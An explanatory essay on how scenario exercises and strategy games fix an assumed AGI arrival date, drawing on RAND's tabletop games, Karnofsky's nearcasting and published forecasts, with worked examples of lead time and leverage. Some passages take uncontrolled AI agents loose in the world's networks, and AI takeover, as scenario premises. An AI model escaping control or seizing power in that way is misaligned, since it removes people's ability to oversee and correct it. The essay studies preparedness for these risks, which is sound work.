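# Fixing an assumed AGI arrival date in scenario exercises and strategy games

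## What an assumed AGI date is and what it is for

An assumed AGI date is an arrival date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that a scenario exercise or strategy game takes as given, whether or not anyone involved believes it. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The organisers pick a date, or a number of months, and ask the players what governments and companies should do in response.

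RAND, an American policy research institute, published a good example in October 2025, a game called Two Moonshots. The players act as the President's senior security advisers. US intelligence agencies inform them that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and they must recommend a response to the President. They then learn in a second briefing that a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims is AGI and wants direct government support. RAND ran the game with six groups. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the advice depended on how much time players thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be.

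### The terms

An assumed AGI date needs a stated definition, because definitions differ enough to change the date. Some require an AI that can perform every intellectual task a person can, at human level or better. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on another RAND game, Robot Insurgency, notes that others stress the ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. Someone who requires a rapid rise past human level will date AGI later than someone who requires only human level, even if they agree about every system that will be built.

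Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its effects. The term means AI whose impact on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it meets any definition of AGI. A set of narrow systems that took over most freight, factory and office work might qualify. A human-level system still confined to its developer's laboratory would be AGI but would not yet have changed much. An exercise about employment probably needs a date for transformative AI, while one about a race between two countries probably needs a date for AGI.

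Organisers often assume something weaker than AGI even when an exercise has an "AGI" label. The same RAND series includes Viral Uplift, an exercise about people misusing AI models to make new biological threats, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten times with 119 participants and report in *Infinite Potential*. That crisis requires a dangerous model, but it could happen well before AGI on most definitions.

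Most of the cases here are tabletop exercises, facilitated discussion games in which people play decision-makers in an invented situation. A run is one playing of an exercise with one group, so Two Moonshots is a single exercise with six runs. An assumed date is the arrival date an exercise takes as given, without any claim that it is likely. A forecast date is a date, or a spread of dates with probabilities, that somebody believes.

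Lead time is the time between the start of the exercise's story and the assumed arrival. It is easy to confuse with the gap between the day of play and the start of the story. Robot Insurgency opens 12 to 18 months after the day of play, with a huge cyberattack that turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. The advisers in the story have no lead time because the agents are already loose, but the real officials who play them have a year or more to act on what they learn.

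### Forecast, conditional claim, assumption

Three sentences about the same year can sound nearly alike:

- "AGI will arrive in 2028" is a forecast. Somebody believes it, and events will settle it. A careful forecaster would attach a probability.
- "If AGI arrives in 2028, no country will have an inspection system ready" is a conditional claim. A person can hold it while thinking 2028 very unlikely. If 2028 passes without AGI, the claim stays unsettled, though evidence on how long inspection systems take to build bears on it today.
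- "Suppose AGI arrives in 2028" is an assumption. It works as an instruction to the people at the table and asserts nothing, so nobody can refute it. They can complain that it is useless, or that it clashes with the rest of the story.

Any conclusion drawn from an assumed AGI date is conditional on that date. If a group assumes that AGI arrives in 2028 and concludes that the government would need emergency powers, its finding is "if AGI arrives in 2028, the government will need emergency powers". People tend to drop the "if" somewhere between the notes and the press summary, so the finding becomes "the government needs emergency powers by 2028", which reads as a forecast the group never made.

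Organisers usually say that they are not forecasting. Girven writes that the aim of the RAND games is preparedness, not prediction. The Future of Life Institute gave a similar warning to entrants in its *Worldbuilding competition*, in which teams designed hopeful futures with AGI in them. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a scenario workshop with the Canadian government. In the resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to approach even unlikely futures with the question "What if they occurred?"

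These disclaimers are fair, but the dates are not arbitrary. Smith and colleagues set their story 12 to 18 months ahead because AI was improving fast and they wanted to see what a crisis in the short term might look like. Cass-Beggs and da Mota go further and recommend that governments prepare now for AGI or something stronger within five years, citing the rate of progress, investment and the declared views of scientists. They openly state this as a belief about likelihood, which seems right, because the belief gives readers a reason to care about a scenario that is otherwise only a supposition. A year in a title makes the supposition harder to distinguish from the belief. Readers can take the year in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in 2025, as a supposition or as a prediction, and the advice that follows has a different standing in each case.

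### What holding the date still buys

The method fits in one line:

outcome = f(policy, actors, rest of the world, date)

Outcomes depend on the policies people choose, who the actors are, what the rest of the world is like, and when AGI arrives. A fixed-date exercise sets the arrival date to a single value *d* and varies some or all of the other factors. In the RAND games, the briefing describes the rest of the world, the participants play the actors, and their recommendations are the policies.

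In a discussion game, players and facilitators use their own judgement of what would follow from what, in place of a written equation for *f*. RAND's recorded "outcomes" are notetakers' accounts of what people recommended and why. They don't show whether the recommendations would have worked.

Fixing the date lets organisers compare runs. All six groups in Two Moonshots heard about the same programme with the same target, so differences in the briefed timeline could not explain why their advice split. Predd and colleagues could then trace the disagreement to participants' convictions. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that would mean short-circuiting normal government process. Others, who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind China, would give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Had half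 the groups heard "12 months" and the other half "ten years", it would be much harder to tell whether the disagreement came from the participants' convictions or from the different timelines.

The four runs are only loosely comparable. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, and the groups differed a lot. Nine of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former government people. Four runs are enough to list the questions that came up every time (in this case, who was behind the attack), but not to say much about which kind of participant prefers which policy.

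Fixing the date also saves time. A RAND session lasts two hours, and experts could easily spend all of it arguing about when AGI will arrive. A stipulated date prevents that argument if it is a rule of the game. In Two Moonshots, the 12-month timeline was part of the story, as the target of a foreign programme, and participants reasonably wondered whether to believe it. They had to judge the technical claims implied by China's timetable, and then the American company's claim as well. RAND may have wanted this, since judging such claims is part of an adviser's job, but it reopened the debate about timelines. An organiser who wants to avoid that debate has to state the date outside the fiction, before the first briefing.

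### What it leaves unmeasured

The price is that a single date can't reveal what the date itself does. Measuring that would take the same policy, actors and world at a second date *d′*, and the difference between the two results:

f(policy, actors, world, *d′*) − f(policy, actors, world, *d*)

A fixed-date exercise yields one of these terms. The problem is worst when the date changes which policy looks better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can either set up an inspection agency, which takes 24 months, or issue an emergency order, which takes one month. For each month it operates before AGI arrives, the agency does three units of good and the order does one.

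| Lead time | Agency | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | 11 |
| 60 months | 3 × 36 = 108 | 59 |

With AGI one year away, the order is the better option and the agency is worthless, but with AGI five years away, the agency is nearly twice as good as the order. The two options are equally good at about 35.5 months, which a group that plays only the 12-month version cannot discover. Its conclusion, "issue the order", is date-sensitive, meaning that it changes when the assumed date moves.

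Combining results from different dates requires a forecast. If someone gives probability *p(d)* to each date *d*, a policy's overall value is the sum of *p(d)* × its value at *d*. A person who gives 20% to the 12-month case and 80% to the 60-month case scores the agency at 86.4 and the order at 49.4, and should build the agency even though it lost in the exercise. With these values, the order scores higher only for someone who gives the 12-month case a probability of at least 82%. Advice for the real world therefore needs both the exercise and a forecast, unless a policy does well at every date worth considering.

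There is decent evidence that the missing term matters in practice. Participants in Two Moonshots heard identical briefings but gave different advice depending on how much time they thought the government had to act. If perceived time affects individuals' advice in this way, stipulating a different time would probably change the advice of whole groups.

The formula makes the method look slightly better than it is by listing "world" and "date" separately. Moving AGI from next year to 2045 also changes the governments, alliances, chips and laws in place when it arrives. With a short lead time, organisers can reasonably leave the world as it is, as Smith and colleagues did when they told players to assume that technology and geopolitics had not changed much. For a date 20 years off, someone has to invent the world, and some of the apparent effect of the date will come from what they invented.

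### Where the format comes from

RAND's AGI games borrow their design from a nuclear exercise of the early 1990s. In *"The Day After..." Study*, conducted for the US Air Force, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) led more than 200 officials, staffers, analysts and journalists through four series of invented crises: a Soviet arsenal slipping out of central control, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, an attack on South Korea, and a nuclear war in South Asia. Teams of six to 12 advised a hypothetical president. They began on "The Day Of" a critical change, moved to "The Day After" nuclear use, and then went back to "The Day Before", months or years earlier, to ask which policies might have prevented or softened the crisis. The exercise took nuclear use as given, just as the later games take the arrival of AGI as given.

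Millot and colleagues considered letting one group play the United States and another the new nuclear power. They rejected this because individual games might go in quite different directions, making participants' strategies hard to compare, and because they expected it to keep the researchers too busy to watch. The same concern for comparability favours a fixed date, though here it applied to a whole storyline.

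RAND then applied the format to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise about a conflict with Iran around the year 2000, which RAND ran six times between January and June 1995. The team had drafted four candidate crises, set in about 1998, 1999, 2000 and 2005. They nearly chose the 2005 crisis, a Chinese move on Taiwan, but judged the Iran crisis more familiar and its time frame more immediate, and left China for a possible second exercise. They also kept rewriting the scenario between sessions, so the six runs are better treated as drafts of one exercise than as six measurements.

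Games about advanced AI appeared from about 2020, among them *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play states and AI companies. Holden Karnofsky's "nearcasting" essays of 2022 made a similar supposition on paper, that transformative AI arrives soon in a world much like today's. RAND then adapted its own format to AGI. Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Lead time matters most in the step called "The Day Before", in which players work backwards to what could have been done earlier. That step was standard in the 1990s, but only some of the AGI sessions include it.

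### The main AI cases

Some of the cases below fix a number of months, and others fix a calendar year and let something else vary within it.

| Case | Form | Date or lead time assumed | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | Tabletop exercise, six runs | 12 months, as the target of a Chinese programme; a US company then claims to have AGI already | Participants and their advice |
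| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | Tabletop exercise, four runs | Story opens 12 to 18 months after the day of play, with rogue AI agents already at large | Participants and their advice |
| *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | One-day workshop, about 30 people | The year 2030, with AI beyond human level in three of five scenarios | AI capability, how well people can control it, number of leading developers |
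| Worldbuilding contest (Future of Life Institute) | Written and artistic entries from 144 teams | The year 2045, with AGI at least five years old | The path from 2022 to 2045, which each team invents |
| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Written scenario | 2027 | Two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race on |

The Canadian workshop comes closest to varying the date. All its scenarios are set in 2030, but in one AI has stalled near its present level and in another it has advanced without reaching AGI, which amounts to moving the arrival past 2030. The scenarios don't isolate the effect of the date, because AI in the stalled world is also easier to control. A policy might succeed there because of the slower pace or because of the better control. The cleanest comparison in the set is between two scenarios with controllable AI far beyond human level, which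 differ in whether one developer has it or several do.

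## Choosing the date

Organisers choose an arrival date for different reasons. Some want a question that experts can answer, or a setting that players will recognise. Others want to unsettle the players, or to study the case in which preparation matters most. A few start from a forecast. All of these reasons except the last favour an early date, whether or not AGI is likely to come early. Even a large number of exercises set in the next two or three years is therefore weak evidence that their designers expect AGI that soon.

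### Making the question answerable

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument from tractability in 2022, in his case for what he calls nearcasting. He was involved in grantmaking at the time and found it hard to say which grants would help. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could speed up science so much that this becomes the most important century in human history, so people should try to influence how it arrives.
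2. It is hard to say what they should do, because an action that helps if events go one way does harm if they go another. Speeding up a careful developer looks wise to someone who mostly fears a reckless rival, and foolish to someone who mostly fears the technology itself.
3. Choosing between such actions requires answers to questions like "How serious is the threat of a world run by misaligned AI?", meaning AI with goals that its makers did not intend.
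4. Those questions are very hard to answer about an event that may be some indeterminate number of decades away.
5. So suppose that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's, and answer the questions for that world.

The last step is nearcasting, which assumes that AGI arrives in a world much like the present. Strictly, it doesn't set a date, but only a near date makes that assumption believable. If an exercise stipulated that AGI arrives in 2045 and nothing else has changed, players would keep disputing the premise.

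Karnofsky expects several benefits from assuming a near date, though he calls all of them speculative. Analysts can start from their answers for a near world and ask how a later world would differ. Near cases also leave people the least time to think once events begin. And analysts can repeat the exercise every few years to see how the recommended actions change, which he describes as a poor feedback loop in a field that has hardly any.

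He also addresses the objection that people reason badly about hypothetical futures, which applies to every exercise here. He accepts that a nearcast will never be as trustworthy as good natural science and expects parts of any nearcast to look silly in hindsight. But he replies that the evidence for the objection is thinner than people assume, and that earlier futurists did not use practices such as putting numerical probabilities on their predictions. This reply supports tabletop exercises less than it supports written analysis, since players in a two-hour session rarely assign probabilities.

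Karnofsky's own nearcast shows the drawback of making a scenario tractable. He imagines a company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to believe that they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma can hold a system back for an extra six to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor overtaking it. Little else has changed from the present. He points out that these assumptions together imply a very fast transition, because a world that still looks ordinary a year beforehand has to change all at once. He thinks the real transition will probably be slower. If a group plays a nearcast and concludes that governments would get almost no warning, that conclusion therefore comes partly from the starting assumptions.

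A commenter on the essay objected to the name "nearcasting", which is modeled on "nowcasting". Nowcasting estimates the present state of something, as when FiveThirtyEight projected who would win an election held that day. Nowcasters in politics and meteorology have a track record and decent feedback, so extending their methods a little is reasonable. Nearcasters have poor feedback, and the commenter thought the similarity to "forecasting" made their work seem more credible by associating it with a different kind of work, particularly where later essays used the term without explaining it. The commenter tentatively suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis" (SPARTA) instead.

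The objection to the name "nearcast" does not affect the method, since none of Karnofsky's five steps depends on the name. But the name does matter for reporting, because a reader who sees "our nearcast for 2028" in a summary will probably take it for a prediction. Writing "we supposed that AGI arrives in 2028" avoids this.

### Staying close to the present

RAND chose a near date for more practical reasons. Smith and colleagues wanted to see what a short-term crisis might look like, and setting the game 12 to 18 months ahead also suits their format. Participants do no preparation for the two-hour session, so there is no time to explain an unfamiliar world. Current and former officials can play in institutions they know, and the weaknesses they find in power grids or military communications exist today.

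Part of the reason was the speed of AI progress, which fits poorly with RAND's instruction to treat technology as largely unchanged. That simplification is tolerable over 12 months but questionable by 18, at least for the AI systems themselves, and the scenario has to assume its one big change, the presence of uncontrolled agents across the world's networks, without explaining how it came about.

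A near date also limits which remedies the players can use. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, participants wanted the government to be able to shut down selected machines, such as vehicles, drones and industrial control systems, and some thought the shutdown switches would have to be built into the hardware. Manufacturers could hardly redesign and replace that much equipment in 18 months. The idea is still useful to RAND, which asks what the country should start building now, but it would be misleading as a finding about what a government could have ready on the assumed date.

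Even a carefully run exercise can leave its date unclear. The four runs of Robot Insurgency began in spring 2025, so the stated gap would place the crisis between spring and autumn 2026. But RAND's summary of the scenario puts the first turn in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year after the sessions. The difference probably did no harm in a discussion about attributing a cyberattack, though it would matter a lot in an exercise about whether an agency could open in time.

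### Surprising the players

Intelligence Rising was designed to make players feel that progress might be faster than they had thought. Each round covers about two years, and the teams playing companies spend research effort to climb a "technology tree", a chart of AI capabilities in which each level unlocks the next, up to radically transformative AI (systems whose effect would compare with that of farming or the steam engine). The arrival date depends on the pace set by the chart and on what the teams fund.

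Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, explain that they set this pace faster than their own median estimates when they built the first official version around 2019 and 2020. They did not intend to persuade anyone that the timetable was accurate. They also had a practical reason to keep the geopolitics familiar throughout the game, because if AI took 30 years, someone would have to invent 30 years of elections and wars.

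The designers now think, "to our chagrin", that the game's sped-up pace matched events better than their own estimates did. This is a good reason to distrust a designer's sense of what counts as unrealistically fast. But it is weak evidence for a general rule of speeding things up, because the designers are judging their own game by impression, without a scored comparison, and the period they can check ends in 2024, before the developments at the top of the chart.

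Halving the average forecast would also be a much stronger assumption now. Around 2020, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AGI was roughly 50 years away. About five years later, it was about five years. Halving the first figure left a designer 25 years, but halving the second leaves two and a half, so the choice of date alone would rule out most new institutions.

Another drawback appears in the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. One lesson is that companies usually outran governments' ability to plan, and that policies were mostly reactive. This result is partly built in, because they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. It is still informative that most players in the government seats failed to do so, including players who knew the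 field well. But how far the governments fell behind depends on a speed that the designers chose for effect.

Surprise is therefore more useful for teaching than for comparing policies. The facilitators report that participants tend to arrive fairly confident about the future of AI and come to appreciate how uncertain it is. This is the facilitators' impression, and they were working on surveys and interviews to check it. If they are right, the fast pace achieved what they wanted, even for players who still thought the timetable was absurd.

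### Going where preparation matters most

Another argument for an early date concedes that AGI will probably come later. What matters on this view is leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AGI arrives at a particular date. The value of preparing for a date is its probability times the leverage there:

value of preparing for *d* = *p(d)* × *L(d)*

In a hypothetical case, someone gives a 10% chance to AGI arriving around 2028 and 30% to the mid-2030s, but believes an hour of preparation does five times as much good if it arrives around 2028. The expected value of that hour is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 for the early date and 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 for the later one. This person should prepare for 2028 even though they think the mid-2030s are three times as likely.

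Everything depends on the five. People who defend a large multiplier usually rely on some mix of these premises:

- **Neglect.** If AGI comes early, few others will have prepared, so each contribution counts for more. If it comes late, governments and companies will have had time to catch up.
- **Danger.** Early arrival is riskier, which leaves more risk for good work to remove.
- **Aim.** Less will have changed, so planners can fit their work to the companies, laws and methods that exist now.
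- **Transfer.** Work done for an early arrival keeps much of its use if AGI comes late, while work that needs ten years is worthless if AGI comes in three.

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines when an hour of work to prevent human extinction and similar disasters does the most good, given that such work is likely to spread over decades. Ord has since argued against giving up slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within the next five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a 20% reduction will not usually change the ranking. For projects that take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that the best option stays best about half the time.

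Ord also doubts that early arrival is still neglected everywhere. He thinks governments and universities do too little about it, but that people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging and begun to bet on it. Others in that community disagree, and say that most researchers working on problems outside technical safety never ask how those problems could be solved if AGI came soon. Both views could be right about different organisations, so a designer has to check whether early arrival is neglected by the exercise's audience.

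The most detailed reply is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The researchers accept that neglect and danger matter, but point out that the argument omits the benefits of a later arrival. More time lets people who care about the problem raise money, train researchers and understand it better. The transition would probably also be slower, so institutions would get more warning and might have human-level AI under control to help them.

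They also point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more in some worlds than in others:

value of work against takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if no takeover happens

The usual argument covers only the first factor. To estimate the second, two researchers, identified as Mia and Will, compared worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each estimated four probabilities: that power does not end up with fewer than 20 people, that no other global catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values hold power, and that society then reflects and bargains well. They multiplied the four, so a score of 1 would mean that a nearly ideal future was certain once takeover was avoided.

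| Estimated value of the future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The two disagree by a factor of three to five about the level, mostly because Will is far more pessimistic about good values, and still both put 2035 on top. In their view, 2027 suffers from a higher risk of extreme concentration of power, and 2045 from the greater influence that China and other authoritarian states would have by then. (Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which narrows the gap without changing the order.)

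To be worth as much as the same effort aimed at 2035, an effort aimed at 2027 has to cut takeover risk by 1.29 times as much on Mia's figures, or 1.54 times as much on Will's. These thresholds don't account for how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 needs the early effort to cut risk by about 2.6 times as much on Mia's figures, or 3.1 times as much on Will's. The early effort could be that much more effective, but this needs an argument.

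The numbers deserve little weight by themselves. The researchers describe several of them as guesses that they can't fully explain, and admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the shortest timeline first. Their argument that leverage depends on what the effort is for and who is making it doesn't rely on the exact numbers. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have the most leverage if AGI comes early. Funders probably have more if it comes nearer 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry. For work on how good the future is if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups, the researchers tentatively favor focusing on arrival dates more than ten years off.

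A designer therefore needs to choose the audience before the date. The leverage argument for an early date is strong for a security council that can issue orders within weeks. It is probably weak for a foundation deciding whether to fund a new research field, and an exercise set in 2028 would mostly teach the foundation's staff that their main tool is useless. People also defend early dates by arguing that being caught unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. That is a separate claim, and checking it requires comparing different dates.

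### Following the forecasts

A designer may simply want a likely date, but forecasts in 2026 vary widely and often concern different events.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who led *AI 2027*, is near the early end of the range of forecasts. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting an interview with him from late July, give his median for full automation of AI research and development as the end of 2028. Earlier in the year he published a full distribution, with a median of 2030, for a more demanding event, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median for full automation of remote work.

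| Forecaster | Event | Median | Range holding the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | End of 2028 | |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |
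| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | |

AI researchers also disagree about the date. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of them in 2022 and 2023 about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecasts ranged from years to centuries. The expected dates moved about 30% closer between the two surveys, so a designer who relies on a forecast has to note when it was made.

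The ranges matter more here than the medians. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but he still gives a 10% chance that AI at the level of top experts arrives after 2050. His distribution puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on anything later. Even the most likely four-year term is therefore probably the wrong one, and the probability is spread too widely for any single year to be likely.

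Designers can easily confuse the most likely arrival year with the median year. The most likely year, or mode, has more probability than any other. The median is the year by which arrival is as likely as not. AGI forecasts have a long tail of late dates, because arrival can't happen before today but could happen a century from now, and this tail makes the median later than the mode.

Kokotajlo's distribution for expert-level AI peaks in 2028 and has its median in 2030. He gives only a 27% chance of arrival by the peak, and he had given at least 10% to arrival by the end of 2027, so the chance of arrival in 2028 is less than a fifth. An exercise set in 2028 would use his most likely year, but on his view AGI would be nearly three times as likely to come after the assumed date as by it. An exercise set in 2030 would use a less likely year, but the assumed date would be as likely to be too early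 as too late.

The mode and the median suit different exercises. The mode fits a detailed story in which events go roughly as expected. A step-by-step account of how AGI arrives is biased early, because it leaves out delays that nobody can name in advance. Project planners know this effect. Someone might schedule a job at four months after writing out every step, but give six months when asked for an overall estimate. The median is better when the only question is whether an institution would be ready in time, since AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after that date. A designer who wants to find out what happens when preparation fails might reasonably choose a date earlier than both.

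*AI 2027* took its year from Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing, according to co-author Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time they had a nearly final draft, but changing the year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland's median was 2031, but he accepted 2027 because he found it plausible and the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view. Critics thought a year between the two medians would have been better, partly because it would have stayed usable for longer. Lifland replied that a year is acceptable if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the author's forecast and the author is open about it. That seems a sensible minimum, though it is much easier to meet if the reason appears on the title page than if a co-author gives it later in a discussion thread.

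In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario by the same team, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 because the United States and China agree to slow down. The team puts the chance of that plan or something like it at 5% to 20%. The date reflects what they think a good policy would achieve and should not be read as a forecast. It is a poor basis for planning for anyone who doubts that the agreement will happen.

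### Choosing and recording the reason

The reasons can support each other, and most exercises will have more than one. Trouble starts when organisers choose a date for one reason and defend it with another, for example by picking 2028 to startle people and then citing a forecaster when somebody complains. A short written procedure, followed before anyone drafts the scenario, makes that harder:

1. Name the people who will use the results and a decision that they might change. If no such decision exists, an early date has no leverage argument behind it.
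2. Define the event. Full automation of AI research, expert-level AI and superintelligence can be years apart in the mind of a single forecaster.
3. Write one sentence that begins "We chose this date because" and gives the main reason. Put secondary reasons after it.
4. Look up at least two forecasts for the same event from people who disagree, and note where the date falls in each: before the most likely year, near the median, or out in the tail. Do this even if probability played no part in the choice.
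5. Record the day of play, the day the story opens and the assumed date as calendar dates, and work out the lead time from them.
6. Name the strongest alternative date and say why it lost. It is the obvious candidate for a second version.
7. Sign and date the record. If forecasts move before the first run, either keep the date and say so, or change it and revise the scenario to match.

For an invented exercise with a finance ministry, the record could fit on half a page:

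| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to set aside emergency funds in next year's budget |
| Event | Full automation of AI research and development |
| Day of play | 1 December 2026 |
| Story opens | 1 March 2027 |
| Assumed date | 1 December 2028 (lead time 21 months) |
| Main reason | Officials can work with the budget rules and ministers they know |
| Secondary reason | Emergency funds matter most if AGI comes before slower measures are ready |
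| Place in the forecasts | About Kokotajlo's median of July 2026; a second forecast for the same event still to find |
| Strongest alternative | 2035, which lost because the exercise concerns a single budget |

The organisers can see from the unfinished entry that they have checked their date against only one person, who expects AGI sooner than most. They can fix that before the invitations go out.

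## Describing the world in which AGI arrives on that date

A date by itself gives players almost nothing to respond to. A finance minister who knows only that AGI arrives on 1 December 2028 can't decide how much money to set aside, because that depends on what the system can do, who has it, how they built it and what else has changed by then. If the organisers leave these facts out, players make their own assumptions about them, and the group discusses different worlds without noticing.

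A single fact about the world can reverse players' advice even when the arrival date stays the same. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, the first briefing described a huge cyberattack without naming a culprit. Participants thought that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond by heading off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive. RAND left the culprit open to see how officials handle that uncertainty. An organiser who leaves out such a fact by accident may get the same split in responses and blame the players.

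### What the date leaves open

The term "AGI" doesn't specify what the AI can do. In Robot Insurgency, uncontrolled agents spread through the world's networks and take over factories. In Viral Uplift, from the same series, Shenk and colleagues had players deal with an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic. Players could reasonably ask whether the same AI could design a vaccine within days. The briefing can include an answer only if its writers have decided what the AI can do, what it can't do yet and how many copies can run at once.

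Who owns AGI matters as much. RAND has also published eight AGI futures, some of which differ mainly in how many actors develop the technology. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised and could strengthen America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", it is centralised, and the United States gains while others trail. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts development after a large-scale AI malfunction. A designer could use 2030 as the arrival date in any of these futures.

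How the developers built the system affects who can copy it. If AGI requires a data centre that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, few companies or governments can build their own, and inspectors know where to look. If it comes from a new algorithm that runs on ordinary hardware, dozens of groups might have it within months. Controls on chip exports could be very useful in the first case and nearly useless in the second.

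The last thing to describe is everything else that could change between the day of play and the assumed date, including elections, laws, alliances, jobs and public opinion. Nobody can list it all, and designers deal with it in two different ways.

### Inserting AGI or inferring the world

The simpler way is to place AGI in today's world, as RAND does when it tells players that little has changed. In its exercise, infrastructure is about as vulnerable as it is now, national politics and foreign relations have roughly the same tone, and current-year conditions hold unless the scenario specifies otherwise. Nearcasting, described above, makes much the same assumption in written analysis.

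The other way is to infer the world from the date, by asking what would have had to happen for AGI to arrive by then.

An everyday example shows the difference. A woman who lives eight hours away by road phones a friend to say she is leaving, and rings his doorbell three hours later. He can picture the day as he expected it, with her arriving early, or he can conclude that she flew and so has no car with her. The first picture is good enough for deciding what to cook, but he needs the second if he was counting on her to drive them both to the beach.

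In symbols, let *A* be AGI arriving by the assumed date and *F* be some fact about the world that is settled before it arrives. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(*A*) for making *A* happen by outside intervention, as opposed to learning that it happened. Then:

insertion: P(*F* | do(*A*)) = P(*F*)

inference: P(*F* | *A*) = P(*A* | *F*) × P(*F*) / P(*A*)

Insertion doesn't change the probability of *F*, because adding AGI to a world can't change that world's past. But inference raises the probability of anything that makes early arrival more likely.

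All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a designer gives a 30% chance that one AI developer is far ahead of the rest. If so, the designer thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by the assumed date, since a single company would have most of the money, chips and talent. If no developer is far ahead, the chance is 10%. In 1,000 imagined worlds, the count comes out like this:

| | One developer far ahead | No developer far ahead | All worlds |
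|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Chance of AGI by the date | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| Worlds with AGI by the date | 60 | 70 | 130 |

AGI arrives by the assumed date in 130 of 1,000 worlds, and one developer is far ahead in 60 of those 130. If AGI arrives by then, the chance that one developer is far ahead is 60/130, or about 46%. A designer who inserts AGI into the present would still put that chance at 30%.

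The gap is big enough to change advice. Suppose, again with invented values, that a government can either negotiate a deal with the leading developer or impose rules on the whole industry. The deal is worth 10 if one developer is far ahead and 2 if its rivals are close behind. The rules are worth 5 either way. If the probability that one developer is far ahead is 30%, the deal has an expected value of 4.4, so the rules are the better choice. At 46%, the deal's expected value is about 5.7, so the deal is better. The two options are equal at 37.5%.

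The 46% depends on the two chances of arrival only through their ratio, so chances of 40% and 20%, or 2% and 1%, would give the same answer. This makes the designer's job a little easier, because it takes less confidence to judge that a lead doubles the chance of early AGI than to judge the chance itself. The two methods give nearly the same answer when the ratio is close to one, as it is when the date is so far off that AGI would probably have come by then anyway. If the chance of arrival is 95% with one developer far ahead and 90% otherwise, the probability of a big lead rises only from 30% to 31%.

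Distant dates are hard to handle because most exercises fix arrival *on* a date rather than *by* it. A scenario in which AGI arrives in 2045 assumes that it didn't arrive in the 2030s, so the designer has to explain the delay. *AI 2040* explains it with an agreement between the United States and China. Without an explanation, players don't know whether they are in a world that regulated AI, one that fought a war over chips, or one in which AGI was hard to build.

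Inference depends on a ratio that nobody really knows, and that may not even be above one. Someone could argue that close competition speeds up AI more than a comfortable lead does. If the two chances in the example swap places, the probability that one developer is far ahead drops from 30% to about 18%. Designers who infer the world from the date can easily write their own theory of AI progress into the briefing, whereas players at least know the present and can check it. Insertion isn't neutral either, because it builds in the abrupt arrival in Karnofsky's nearcast.

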